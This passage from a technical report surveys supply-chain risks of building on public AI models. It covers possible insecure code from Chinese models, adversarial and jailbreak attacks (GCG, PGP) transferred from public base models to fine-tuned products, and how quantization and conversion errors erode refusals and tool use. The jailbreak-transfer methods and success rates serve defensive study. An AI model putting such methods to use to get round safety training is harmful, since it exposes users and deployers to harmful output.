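If political training caused the insecure code, one would expect censorship and insecure code to go together more closely than they do in two of the models. Kimi K2.5 refused political tasks much as the other Chinese models did, yet its code was no worse for the US agency. CrowdStrike found similar or stronger effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, although that model censored only 0.15 per cent of the prompts in *R1dacted*.

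The remaining possibility is noise, including language models' ordinary sensitivity to wording. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) tested ten models and found that all wrote more vulnerable code when the request was less well specified. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about very small changes. An irrelevant phrase about the customer might therefore shift the results without any political cause.

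American models also often write insecure code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), four of them produced vulnerable code for 60 to 68 per cent of 50 ordinary prompts. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the average across the five models tested only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. These rates can't be compared with R1's 19 per cent because the definitions of "vulnerable" differ.

Few tests have given political prompts to American models. CrowdStrike also ran its prompts on Western models, but for those it mostly published only baseline results. Booz Allen's study includes one American model, Claude, and its charts cover only the US agency. A fairer comparison would also include code that several American models wrote for customers the US government opposes.

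Noise could explain much of what these companies have published. It is plausible but unproven that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. The idea that it was planted deliberately has the least support.

### What ordinary evaluations may miss

In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (finding 5). According to the foreword, products built on these models carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing where they came from.

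The committees are right that ordinary evaluations can miss the reported differences, whatever their cause. Standard coding benchmarks don't include information about the customer, and Booz Allen notes that companies usually run each acceptance test only once. A builder would need about 400 answers with the sensitive phrase and 400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent.

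The claim about derived products is too broad. Abeja's model supports it, but the distilled models were built from a Chinese model's answers and have almost none of its overt censorship.

Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that there was too little evidence to generalise about Chinese models. He also doubted that a real government employee would mention the FBI in a coding request. Heim replied that coding agents automatically read existing files, which may name the agency in a licence notice at the top. Still, he expected the difference in security to be small in practice. The developers of the four Chinese models did not respond to Fox News.

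None of these tests covered the products of Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor, the three companies the committees investigated. Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model whose code was no less secure when written for the US government, according to Booz Allen.

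## Attacks worked out on the public base model

A public base model can expose a product built on it to attack even if nobody has tampered with the base model. An attacker normally searches for adversarial inputs on a copy of the target model. If the builder keeps the fine-tuned weights private, the attacker can search on the public base model instead. The two models represent inputs internally in similar ways, so an input that causes an error in the base model often causes one in the fine-tuned model too.

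### Image classifiers with a known base

Wang, Yao and colleagues described the problem for image recognition in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). They called the base model the teacher and the fine-tuned model the student. The attacker has the teacher's weights but not the student's weights or training data.

Suppose the builder freezes the early layers, and let $h(x)$ be the values that the last frozen layer produces for a picture $x$. The attacker slightly alters $x$ to get a picture $x'$ that the teacher represents almost like $x_t$, a picture of someone else:

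$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert h(x') - h(x_t) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

Here $d$ measures the visible distortion and $P$ is its limit. If the frozen layers produce the same output for two pictures, both get the same label however the builder trains the remaining layers. The latent backdoors described earlier rely on the same property, but here the attacker alters only the picture, not the model.

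A small alteration can rarely produce a perfect match, but a close one may be enough. If the student adds a single linear layer, a mismatch of size $m$ can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most $m$ times the sum of the lengths of their weight vectors. If each vector has length 2 and the target class would lead by 6 points with a perfect match, it stays ahead for any mismatch below 1.5.

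Wang and colleagues found this weakness in student models that recognised faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. The face model's teacher, VGG-Face, was trained to recognise 2,622 people, and the student was trained to recognise 65 others. Training only the last layer gave the student its highest accuracy, 98.55 per cent, but also left the most layers identical to those of the public model.

This attack requires a picture of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Rezaei and Liu (2019) removed that requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. They also used VGG-Face, which describes a face by 4,096 features. The builder's final layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each person and converts the sums into probabilities. A real face activates many features moderately. Rezaei and Liu instead made pictures that drive one feature to an extreme value and leave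 the rest near zero, so the answer depends almost entirely on which person has the largest weight for that feature.

Suppose two people's weights for a feature are 0.02 and 0.01, and no other feature is active. A value of 24, about the average for the most active feature in a real face, gives the first person a probability of only 56 per cent, while a value of 1,000 gives 99.995 per cent.

When the system could recognise five people, 87.8 per cent of these pictures made it identify one of them with at least 99 per cent confidence. With 20 people, the rate was 79.2 per cent. Random photographs of strangers had the same effect 12.6 per cent of the time. The pictures need not look like a face, so the attack is most useful against unattended systems. An attacker can make them once and try them on any system built on VGG-Face. Limiting login attempts gives little protection, because the first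 picture will probably work. An alternative method that used only the finished system's outputs needed about a million queries and succeeded 76.1 per cent of the time.

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, tested an attacker who doesn't know what the product classifies or how many classes it has. They trained a new final layer on a frozen ImageNet network to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10. They then altered the test pictures using only the public ImageNet weights, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's error rate rose from 22.1 to 66.2 per cent. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4 per cent, so about half of the increase came from general sensitivity to disturbance.

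### A larger comparison

These early studies each covered a few models, most of them with frozen layers. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones (base models without their final classification layer). They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers), added either one or three new layers, and trained either only those layers or all the weights. In over 20,000 comparisons, they designed an attack on one classifier and tried it on another from the same backbone.

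They also tested a simpler attack that uses only the backbone $B$. It alters a picture so as to increase

$$1 - \cos\big(B(x),\, B(x')\big)$$

which is 0 when the backbone represents the original and the altered picture in the same way, and grows as the two representations diverge. This attack came close to one with full access to the fine-tuned classifier, and it worked better than almost all the attacks designed on other classifiers. Training all the weights greatly weakened the attacks designed on other classifiers, but the backbone attack remained highly effective.

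In a further test with one backbone, Arakelyan and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker the builder's dataset and almost all of the training recipe, but not the resulting weights. The attacker did no better than with the backbone alone. A builder therefore gains little from hiding its recipe if the attacker knows the backbone.

The paper's average success rates for each backbone ranged from 48 to 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, 64 to 99 on CIFAR-100, 25 to 50 on flowers and 44 to 50 on pets. These rates are the share of altered pictures that the classifiers got wrong, including any they would have got wrong anyway. The highest CIFAR figures came from backbones pretrained to colour in black-and-white pictures. Random guessing among 100 classes is wrong 99 per cent of the time, so the CIFAR-100 classifiers built on those backbones did no better than chance on the altered pictures, and they may have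 been inaccurate even on unaltered ones.

The paper also reports that the backbone attack beats a strong attack that relies only on querying the model. This comparison is weak, and less informative than the one with a full-access attack, because the query-only attack was allowed ten queries per picture, and the paper notes that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

### Jailbreaks on fine-tuned language models

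*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether jailbreaks transfer in the same way. In its threat model, the attacker knows which public model the product started from and has that model's weights, but doesn't know the fine-tuning data or settings. The attacker also can't send the product any trial questions, a stricter limit than most real attackers face.

Tan and colleagues used eight base models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. All were chat versions that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The team fine-tuned all the weights of each model separately on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics), producing 40 private models to attack. Without a jailbreak, the fine-tuned models, like the base models, still refused nearly all harmful requests.

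Tan and colleagues measured the transfer success rate, the share of all $N$ prompts that work on both the source model and the target:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f_{\text{source}}(x_i)\big) \wedge J\big(f_{\text{target}}(x_i)\big)$$

$J$ is 1 if another language model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\wedge$ means that both must be 1. The rate therefore can't exceed the attack's success on the source model. GCG, an older method that uses a model's gradients to choose text to add to a request, succeeded on Llama 2 7B for 45 per cent of requests. The average transfer rate to the model's five fine-tuned variants was 24.4 per cent, which suggests that a little over half of the working jailbreaks still worked after fine-tuning. For the eight base models, the same calculation gives between 36 and 56 per cent.

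GCG succeeded 47.4 per cent of the time when the researchers ran it directly on the variants of Llama 2 7B, about twice as often as when they had access only to the base model.

GCG jailbreaks transferred better to a model from its own base than from unrelated bases. In one test, researchers designed prompts jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a model derived from it. The prompts had a transfer rate of 40.2 per cent on variants of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 per cent on variants of Llama 2 13B and 1.4 per cent on those of Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 13B has the same developer and much the same training as Llama 2 7B but different weights, so shared weights seem to matter much more here than a shared family name.

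### Signs of transfer in the base model

To find out why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't, Tan and colleagues examined the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while processing a prompt. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether a jailbreak would also work on fine-tuned variants, then tested it on a variant left out of training. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were about 75 per cent accurate from roughly the 15th layer onwards. Accuracy was about the same when the variant left out was the mathematics model and the training examples came only from other tasks.

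This suggests that the base model already contains much of what determines whether a jailbreak survives fine-tuning. The paper's formula also counts a jailbreak as non-transferable if it failed on the base model. If the test included such prompts, some of the accuracy may have come from recognising attacks that had already failed there.

Tan and colleagues then built an attack, PGP, that uses this signal to favour prompts likely to transfer. It raised the average transfer rate on variants of Llama 2 7B from 24.4 to 69.6 per cent, and the rates for the other base models were between 62.6 and 89.0 per cent. PGP needs a few other models fine-tuned from the same base to learn the signal. Popular base models are easier to exploit because the attacker can download these models.

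The judge may somewhat overstate how harmful PGP is. Two people read 50 answers that the judge had counted as harmful, all from a Llama 2 7B variant. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37, and the other 13 were vague or incomplete. If that proportion holds for the variant as a whole, the attack produced usable harmful content for about 51 per cent of requests instead of the reported 69 per cent.

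PGP also worked on other kinds of derived model. On Llama 2 7B variants, the rate was 72 per cent with a LoRA adapter, 62 per cent after further training on human preferences, and 70 per cent with the weights rounded to 4 bits. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Two 70-billion-weight models had rates of 52 to 64 per cent, but Tan and colleagues adapted those only with LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged. None of the base models is newer than 2024, and the fine-tuning was a single pass through a modest dataset. The results therefore provide little evidence about a product such as Composer 2, which had far more training on top of its public base model.

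### How well the defences work

Keeping the base model's identity secret could help considerably against GCG, because prompts designed on the wrong model often fail. PGP depends less on having the right base model. Its prompts usually worked best on variants of the model they were designed on, but many mismatched pairs still had transfer rates above 60 per cent. Prompts designed on Llama 2 13B were much weaker, averaging about 37 per cent on other models' variants. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because companies often advertise which model they used and others can frequently infer it from a product's answers.

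Training more layers is a limited defence. In Rezaei and Liu's face system, the attack weakened as the builder retrained more of the existing layers, but accuracy also fell because there was so little data. Using three new layers instead of one reduced the attack's success only from 87.8 to 85.7 per cent, while accuracy fell from 99.1 to 95.5 per cent. Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack still worked when all the weights could change, and PGP still worked on the fully fine-tuned language models. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data also made little difference to PGP. A different defence, ReMoS, chooses which of the base model's weights to keep.

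With robust pretraining, the upstream developer addresses the cause more directly by training the base model to resist adversarial inputs. If small changes to a picture barely affected the model's internal representation of it, attacks on that representation would need larger and more visible changes. But none of these experiments tested robust pretraining. The 21 backbones that Arakelyan and colleagues used all had ordinary pretraining, and the language models had only the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

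Input filters can work well against an attack with an obvious signature. Rezaei and Liu found that the most active feature never exceeded 47.22 in the real faces they checked, while their attack aimed for 1,000. When they kept the attack pictures below a limit of 50, the success rate fell far below 1 per cent, though such a limit could also reject some genuine faces. Adding a "none of these people" class was less effective, at best reducing the attack's success rate to 41.4 per cent while accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent. A different kind of final classifier, which models what real activations look like, rejected every attack picture and was 95.6 per cent accurate, but it misidentified 7.4 per cent of random strangers as people it was trained to recognise.

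*Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds separate checking models to the student. Each checker is a heavily pruned network (one with many connections removed) that distinguishes only two classes. After the student classifies a picture, the system runs the picture through five checkers that cover the chosen class, and rejects it if any checker gives a different answer. This stopped over 90 per cent of the attacks that Wang and colleagues had devised and reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues had reported success with their own defence, but in Wu and colleagues' tests the earlier defences stopped only about 20 per cent of attacks on faces and 40 per cent on traffic signs.

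This design makes some loss of accuracy hard to avoid. If each checker wrongly disagrees on 2 per cent of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, five checkers together reject almost 10 per cent. The system also needs a checker for every pair of classes, or 3,403 checkers for the 83 people in the face test.

Tan and colleagues also tested defenses for language models. A filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability had no effect on PGP for any of the eight base models, because the prompts read like ordinary language. Safety reminders in the prompt usually helped only slightly, and adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the rate by 3 to 20 points. The tests did not include a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for harmful content, so they don't show how well PGP would work against a product that has one.

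### Disguising the base model before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the builder secretly reorders and rescales the base model's weights in ways that cancel out. For example, a language model determines which earlier words to attend to by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, so doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the product unchanged.

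The table shows average transfer rates, in per cent, for the five variants of each base model. The existing defence in the fourth column is circuit breakers, which alter the model's internal representations to interrupt harmful answers.

| Base model | GCG, no defence | PGP, no defence | PGP, circuit breakers | PGP, PGP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 69.6 | 54.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 16.4 |
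| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 75.8 | 61.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 | 89.0 | 66.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8 | 71.0 | 60.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 86.2 | 58.8 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 23.4 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6 | 85.6 | 66.2 | 33.8 |

PGP-Guard did little harm to ordinary performance in tests on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.3 per cent with PGP-Guard and 28.3 per cent without it. The share of generated programs with valid syntax fell from 83.1 to 80.0 per cent on one programming dataset and from 100 to 96.1 per cent on the other. A program with valid syntax may still not work, so the loss of quality could be larger than these figures suggest.

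It is not clear why PGP-Guard works so well. Tan and colleagues argue that it gives the private model different internal representations from the public one. But before fine-tuning, the disguised model gives the same output as the public model for every input, both at each layer and overall, so every jailbreak works equally well on both. Any protection must therefore come from how the disguise alters fine-tuning.

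Reordering alone should have no effect, because standard training then produces the same model with its parts in a different order. Rescaling can have an effect because, with plain gradient descent, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights makes the queries learn a quarter as fast and the keys four times as fast. It is uncertain whether this can explain a fall from 69.6 to 18.2 per cent, and testing reordering and rescaling separately would be worthwhile.

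The defence also depends on keeping the final weights private. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who had them could roughly work out the secret changes. Random guessing was much less useful. They made ten guesses for each of three base models, and the best results averaged 29.9 per cent. PGP-Guard therefore suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not one that publishes its fine-tuned weights.

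## Errors introduced by quantizing and converting checkpoints

A mistake in quantizing or converting a released checkpoint can leave users with a model that behaves differently from the one its developer tested. Quantization slightly changes almost every weight, and conversion to another format requires reproducing the tokenizer, the chat template and every calculation. An attacker can also prepare weights so that quantization activates planted behaviour, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025).

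### How rounding loses information

A quantizer divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale. For example, a group might contain the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 2.8, each of which has to become an integer from −7 to 7. The largest weight sets the scale, which is 2.8 / 7 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 and rounding gives 0, −1, 1 and 7, and multiplying by 0.4 again gives 0, −0.4, 0.4 and 2.8. The first weight is now 0, and the third is 29 per cent too large.

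Without the outlier of 2.8, the scale would be 0.50 / 7, or about 0.071. The other three weights would come back as 0.14, −0.50 and 0.29, and the largest error would be 0.024, one fifth of the 0.12 error with the outlier included.

Quantizing weights in smaller groups limits the damage from outliers but takes more space, because each group needs its own scale. If every group stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, a 4-bit weight takes up an average of 4.5 bits in groups of 64 and 5 bits in groups of 32. Adding a bit to each weight roughly halves the distance between neighbouring levels, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

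### GGUF types, calibration data and mixed precision

GGUF files come in more than a dozen types, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains how the main ones work. In Q4_0, an older 4-bit type, 32 weights share one scale, much as in the example above. Q4_1 adds an offset, so a group of mostly positive weights doesn't waste levels on negative numbers.

The most widely used types are the k-quants, such as Q4_K_M. They collect 256 weights into a block, split it into smaller groups, and quantize the groups' scales and offsets too. The quantizer doesn't simply take the scale from the largest weight. It tries several scales $s$ and offsets $m$, and keeps the pair with the smallest value of

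$$\sum_i a_i \left(w_i - (s\,q_i + m)\right)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the original weight, $q_i$ its integer and $a_i$ an estimate of its importance. In the basic method, the importance depends only on the size of the weight.

Calibration data can provide a better estimate of each weight's importance. The quantizer runs sample text through the model and records which weights affect the results most. GGUF's i-quants, such as IQ2_XXS, depend on this step, and many people who upload k-quants also use it. Outside GGUF, the common methods AWQ and GPTQ also need calibration text. AWQ rescales the most important weights so that rounding harms them less, while GPTQ rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.

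Most GGUF types also use mixed precision, so some layers get more bits than the name suggests. The S, M or L at the end of a k-quant's name indicates how many. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured an average of 2.79 bits per weight in a "2-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B, with about 3.6 in the attention layers and 4.5 in the output layer. A "4-bit" copy of the same model averaged 5.2 bits, and one of Gemma-4-31B averaged 4.9. Two copies with the same label may therefore differ in how much information they have lost.

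### Average scores by bit width and method

Kurt made 13 GGUF copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same five benchmarks on each. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Type | Reduction in file size (%) | Average score | Mathematics score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 69.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
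| Q8_0 | 46.9 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.4 | 69.2 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 73.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

The average score hardly changes down to about 4 bits, and the small gain at Q5_0 is probably noise. Q3_K_L scores higher on average than Q4_0 despite being smaller, so the quantization method matters as well as the number of bits. The smallest copy lost over nine points on mathematics but less than one point on a test of common sense.

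Quantization reduces performance more on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on inputs of 64,000 tokens or more and on long answers. The 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, a common default in software libraries. Some individual losses were much larger. On one test of finding facts in long texts, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6.

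Losses in that test were also larger outside English. The 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but BNB-nf4 lowered them by 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in less common ones. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) found a clearer disadvantage for less common languages. Across 55 languages, 4-bit copies often preserved translation quality for the major ones, but quality fell for the others, most of all at 2 bits. GGUF copies were the most consistent.

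Most calibration text is in English, which could make quantization hurt performance more in other languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) compared English, Norwegian and Malayalam calibration text for quantizing Llama 3.3 70B and found no significant differences on English or Norwegian questions. Marie and Fujita found that calibrating in the matching language helped mainly at very low bit widths, so both results could be right.

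### Changed answers behind a steady score

Quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips.

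The two kinds of flip, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, nearly cancel out. This is surprising, because a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. It happens because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On a test of general knowledge, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small errors in the weights therefore change wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

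Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. About 30 of them become wrong. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers change, and if a third of those become right, the model gains about 18 right answers. The score falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. A company that uses the model to approve or reject requests would treat all 48 cases differently.

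### Tool calls

Quantization damage can go unnoticed in agents, which act by calling software tools, because they can correct their mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang et al., 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a phone company. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7 per cent of cases at 16 bits and 65.4 per cent at 4 bits, an insignificant difference. But the share of its calls that named a tool not on its list rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent.

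Almost all of these were mistakes that the original model also made, but less often. The test allows ten failed calls before it ends a case, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two copies grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Prompting the agent to read the error message and correct its call repaired the damage.

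Only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise in errors at 4 bits, and Qwen3.6 models invented tools in fewer than 1 per cent of calls at either precision. The 8-bit copies invented no more tools than the originals. Builders can therefore get a rough warning by checking the original model, because one that already calls the wrong tools occasionally is at greater risk from quantization.

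*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, whose 4-bit copies can keep their final accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways. However, *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks, or how the software reads a tool call, can change which copy looks better.

### Refusals

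A quantized copy can refuse fewer harmful requests than the original even when its general performance holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by more than ten percentage points. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate 68 points lower than the original's, although its text quality score was 8.5 points higher.

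Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies had this problem. Q4_K_M did much better. It changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, as judged by another language model.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B and a simple 4-bit copy of it. The original complied with 45.0 per cent of them and the copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the drop was not a clear gain in safety. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya forced its answers to begin with a few compliant words, it produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original.

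Kadadekar had found the opposite for Llama 3.2 3B, whose AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates 21 to 23 points lower. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used different quantizers and Kadadekar asked for harmful content directly instead of using jailbreaks.

Kaya's further tests suggest why results vary so much. Random errors as large as the rounding errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift in behaviour, and scaling them up or down changed the shift almost in proportion. The change in refusals thus depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors, and Q4_K_M, which has a different pattern, left both models' behaviour intact. Kaya tested only small models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to large ones.

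Some quantized copies are broken. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that a copy of Gemma 7B made with SmoothQuant gave invalid answers to 99.8 per cent of prompts in a safety test. Four other methods changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. A builder would notice the broken copy at once, but could miss a drop in refusals until someone made a harmful request.

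### Social bias

Average bias scores can also hide changes that cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized copies with the ten models they came from. Up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average did not change. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit copies changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit ones.

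The changes varied by group, with bias worsening by up to 18.6 per cent for some and improving by up to 14.1 per cent for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable. An automatic safety classifier labelled the free-form answers, and on two of the four free-form datasets many of the answers it marked as biased were not biased.

It is less clear whether quantization makes models more biased overall. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization can increase stereotyping and unfair decisions, with less effect on toxic language. Hua and colleagues found no general trend in either direction.

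Ferrara's results show that the measured rate of stereotyping can depend heavily on the judge. Ferrara asked quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B open-ended questions that left room for stereotypes. As compression increased, a small judge from the same model family found stereotypes in 4.2, 5.3 and 7.8 per cent of answers. An independent judge found them in 23.8, 26.7 and 26.6 per cent, with no steady rise. At every compression level, the copies were about 97 per cent accurate on a multiple-choice bias test, so that test would not have revealed the stereotypes.

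### Wrong tokenizer rules

Conversion can damage a model even when every weight is correct. Before a tokenizer looks up tokens, it uses rules to split the text into pieces. If the original rules allow at most three digits in a piece, 3333 becomes 333 and 3. A converted copy with different rules might produce 33 and 33. The text looks the same to a person, but the model receives numbers split in a way that its training never included.

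In April 2024 the developers of llama.cpp, the main program for running GGUF files, worked on a correction for this kind of fault, *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization*. With this change, the converter identifies a model's pre-tokenization rules and labels the file with their name so that llama.cpp can apply them. Many earlier GGUF copies of Meta's Llama 3 lacked the label. Updated versions of llama.cpp ran these copies with default rules and displayed a warning that output quality would be degraded.

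This did not fix copies that people had already uploaded. In the Hugging Face discussion *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod had to ask whether one publisher had corrected its files. YearZero's thread, *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?*, describes two repairs that other users tried. One was to swap two patterns in the original tokenizer file and convert the model again. The other changed the pattern inside llama.cpp, which avoided another conversion, but the user who suggested it had checked only one test.

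Users sometimes blamed the tokenizer for faults it did not cause. A discussion titled *llama 3 bug found with gguf losing data* links to a series of posts about a supposed bug, and the last post concluded that the tokenizer was probably not at fault.

The label can also be present but wrong. In *I've received a report of an issue with with loading these GGUFs*, a user found that the converter had labelled a Llama 3 model "smaug-bpe" instead of "llama-bpe", and some older programs could not load the file. Editing the label fixed the problem without changing the weights. More recently, in *fix*, raphaelbgr traced incoherent output from converted copies of Microsoft's BitNet models to converters that never wrote the correct label. The llama.cpp project now automatically checks that its list of known tokenizers is up to date.

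### Start tokens, chat templates and stop tokens

Input to many language models should begin with a special start token. The chat template and the program that runs the model can each add this token, so the model may receive two of them or none. Neither mistake is visible in the conversation on the screen, but comparing the token IDs that reach the model with those from the original software reveals both.

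The chat template also determines how earlier messages and tool descriptions appear in the model's input. A small difference, such as a missing marker before the assistant's turn, can change what the model does next. Someone can alter a template maliciously, but ordinary incompatibilities can also cause errors.

One such case involved Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the nearly perfect tool calling of Moonshot's own service. The engineer used Moonshot's public test to find the faults, and the resulting advice was to use only versions of the model whose templates Moonshot had updated after a certain point. Moonshot updated the templates separately for two Kimi K2 releases. A copy made before its release was updated keeps the old template until someone replaces it.

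A stop token marks the end of an answer. If the copy specifies the wrong one, the program can keep generating text after the model has finished its answer correctly. In *Warning*, supercharge19 reported something similar with a 4-bit copy of a Llama 3 model, which went "on and on" after it should have stopped. The same file produced the warning about tokenizer rules, and the user suggested quantizing the model again. If the stop token was at fault, though, correcting that setting would have been enough.

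### Unsupported operations and numerical precision

A converter must express every calculation in the original model using operations that the new format supports. This is often difficult with ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. If an operation has no equivalent, the converter can stop with an error or build a substitute from several others. Stopping is safer, because a slightly wrong substitute may produce a file that loads normally but gives bad answers.

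The bug report *error loading model* describes a GGUF file that failed to load because the program did not recognise its tokenizer type, "qwen2". This kind of failure is safer because nobody could mistake the copy for a working one.

Two programs may run identical weights at different precision. Models often choose the next token by comparing scores, and a common 16-bit format called bfloat16 can represent scores between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Scores of 20.02 and 20.06 both become 20, so the program has to break a tie that would not exist at higher precision. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found exact ties for the highest score at 0.15 to 6.21 per cent of positions, depending on the model and text.

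A single different token can change the rest of an answer. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies reproduced the original model's whole answer in only 7 to 35 per cent of cases, although their overall rates of harmful answers did not change significantly. Requiring identical output is therefore too strict a test for a quantized copy.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

Many developers pay a host to run a model, and each host chooses its own precision, templates and software. Moonshot AI found that these choices affected its Kimi models and that users comparing prices and speed could easily overlook the differences. It therefore published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends the same requests to different hosts and compares their tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

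In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, the model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 on its faster one. On Fireworks, the host through which Cursor later used Kimi K2.5, it made 1,703. All the calls had the correct format, so a test of format alone would have missed that the model called tools 13 per cent less often on Fireworks than on Moonshot's standard service. Answers varied randomly, but the gap between Moonshot's two services was much smaller, so randomness is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The totals are not enough to identify which of Fireworks' choices contributed to the drop.

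Moonshot AI has since extended its checks to images, long answers and complete programming tasks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says long answers expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The company also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to correct faults at their source.

### Testing a copy against its original

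A builder should first compare the token IDs that the original software and the converted copy produce for the same texts, because these must match exactly, including the start and stop tokens. Any difference is a conversion fault, since quantizing the weights does not affect the tokenizer. The test texts should include long numbers, unusual spacing, several languages and a full conversation with tool calls.

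The next step is to compare output probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position the builder records how likely each one considers every possible next token. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,
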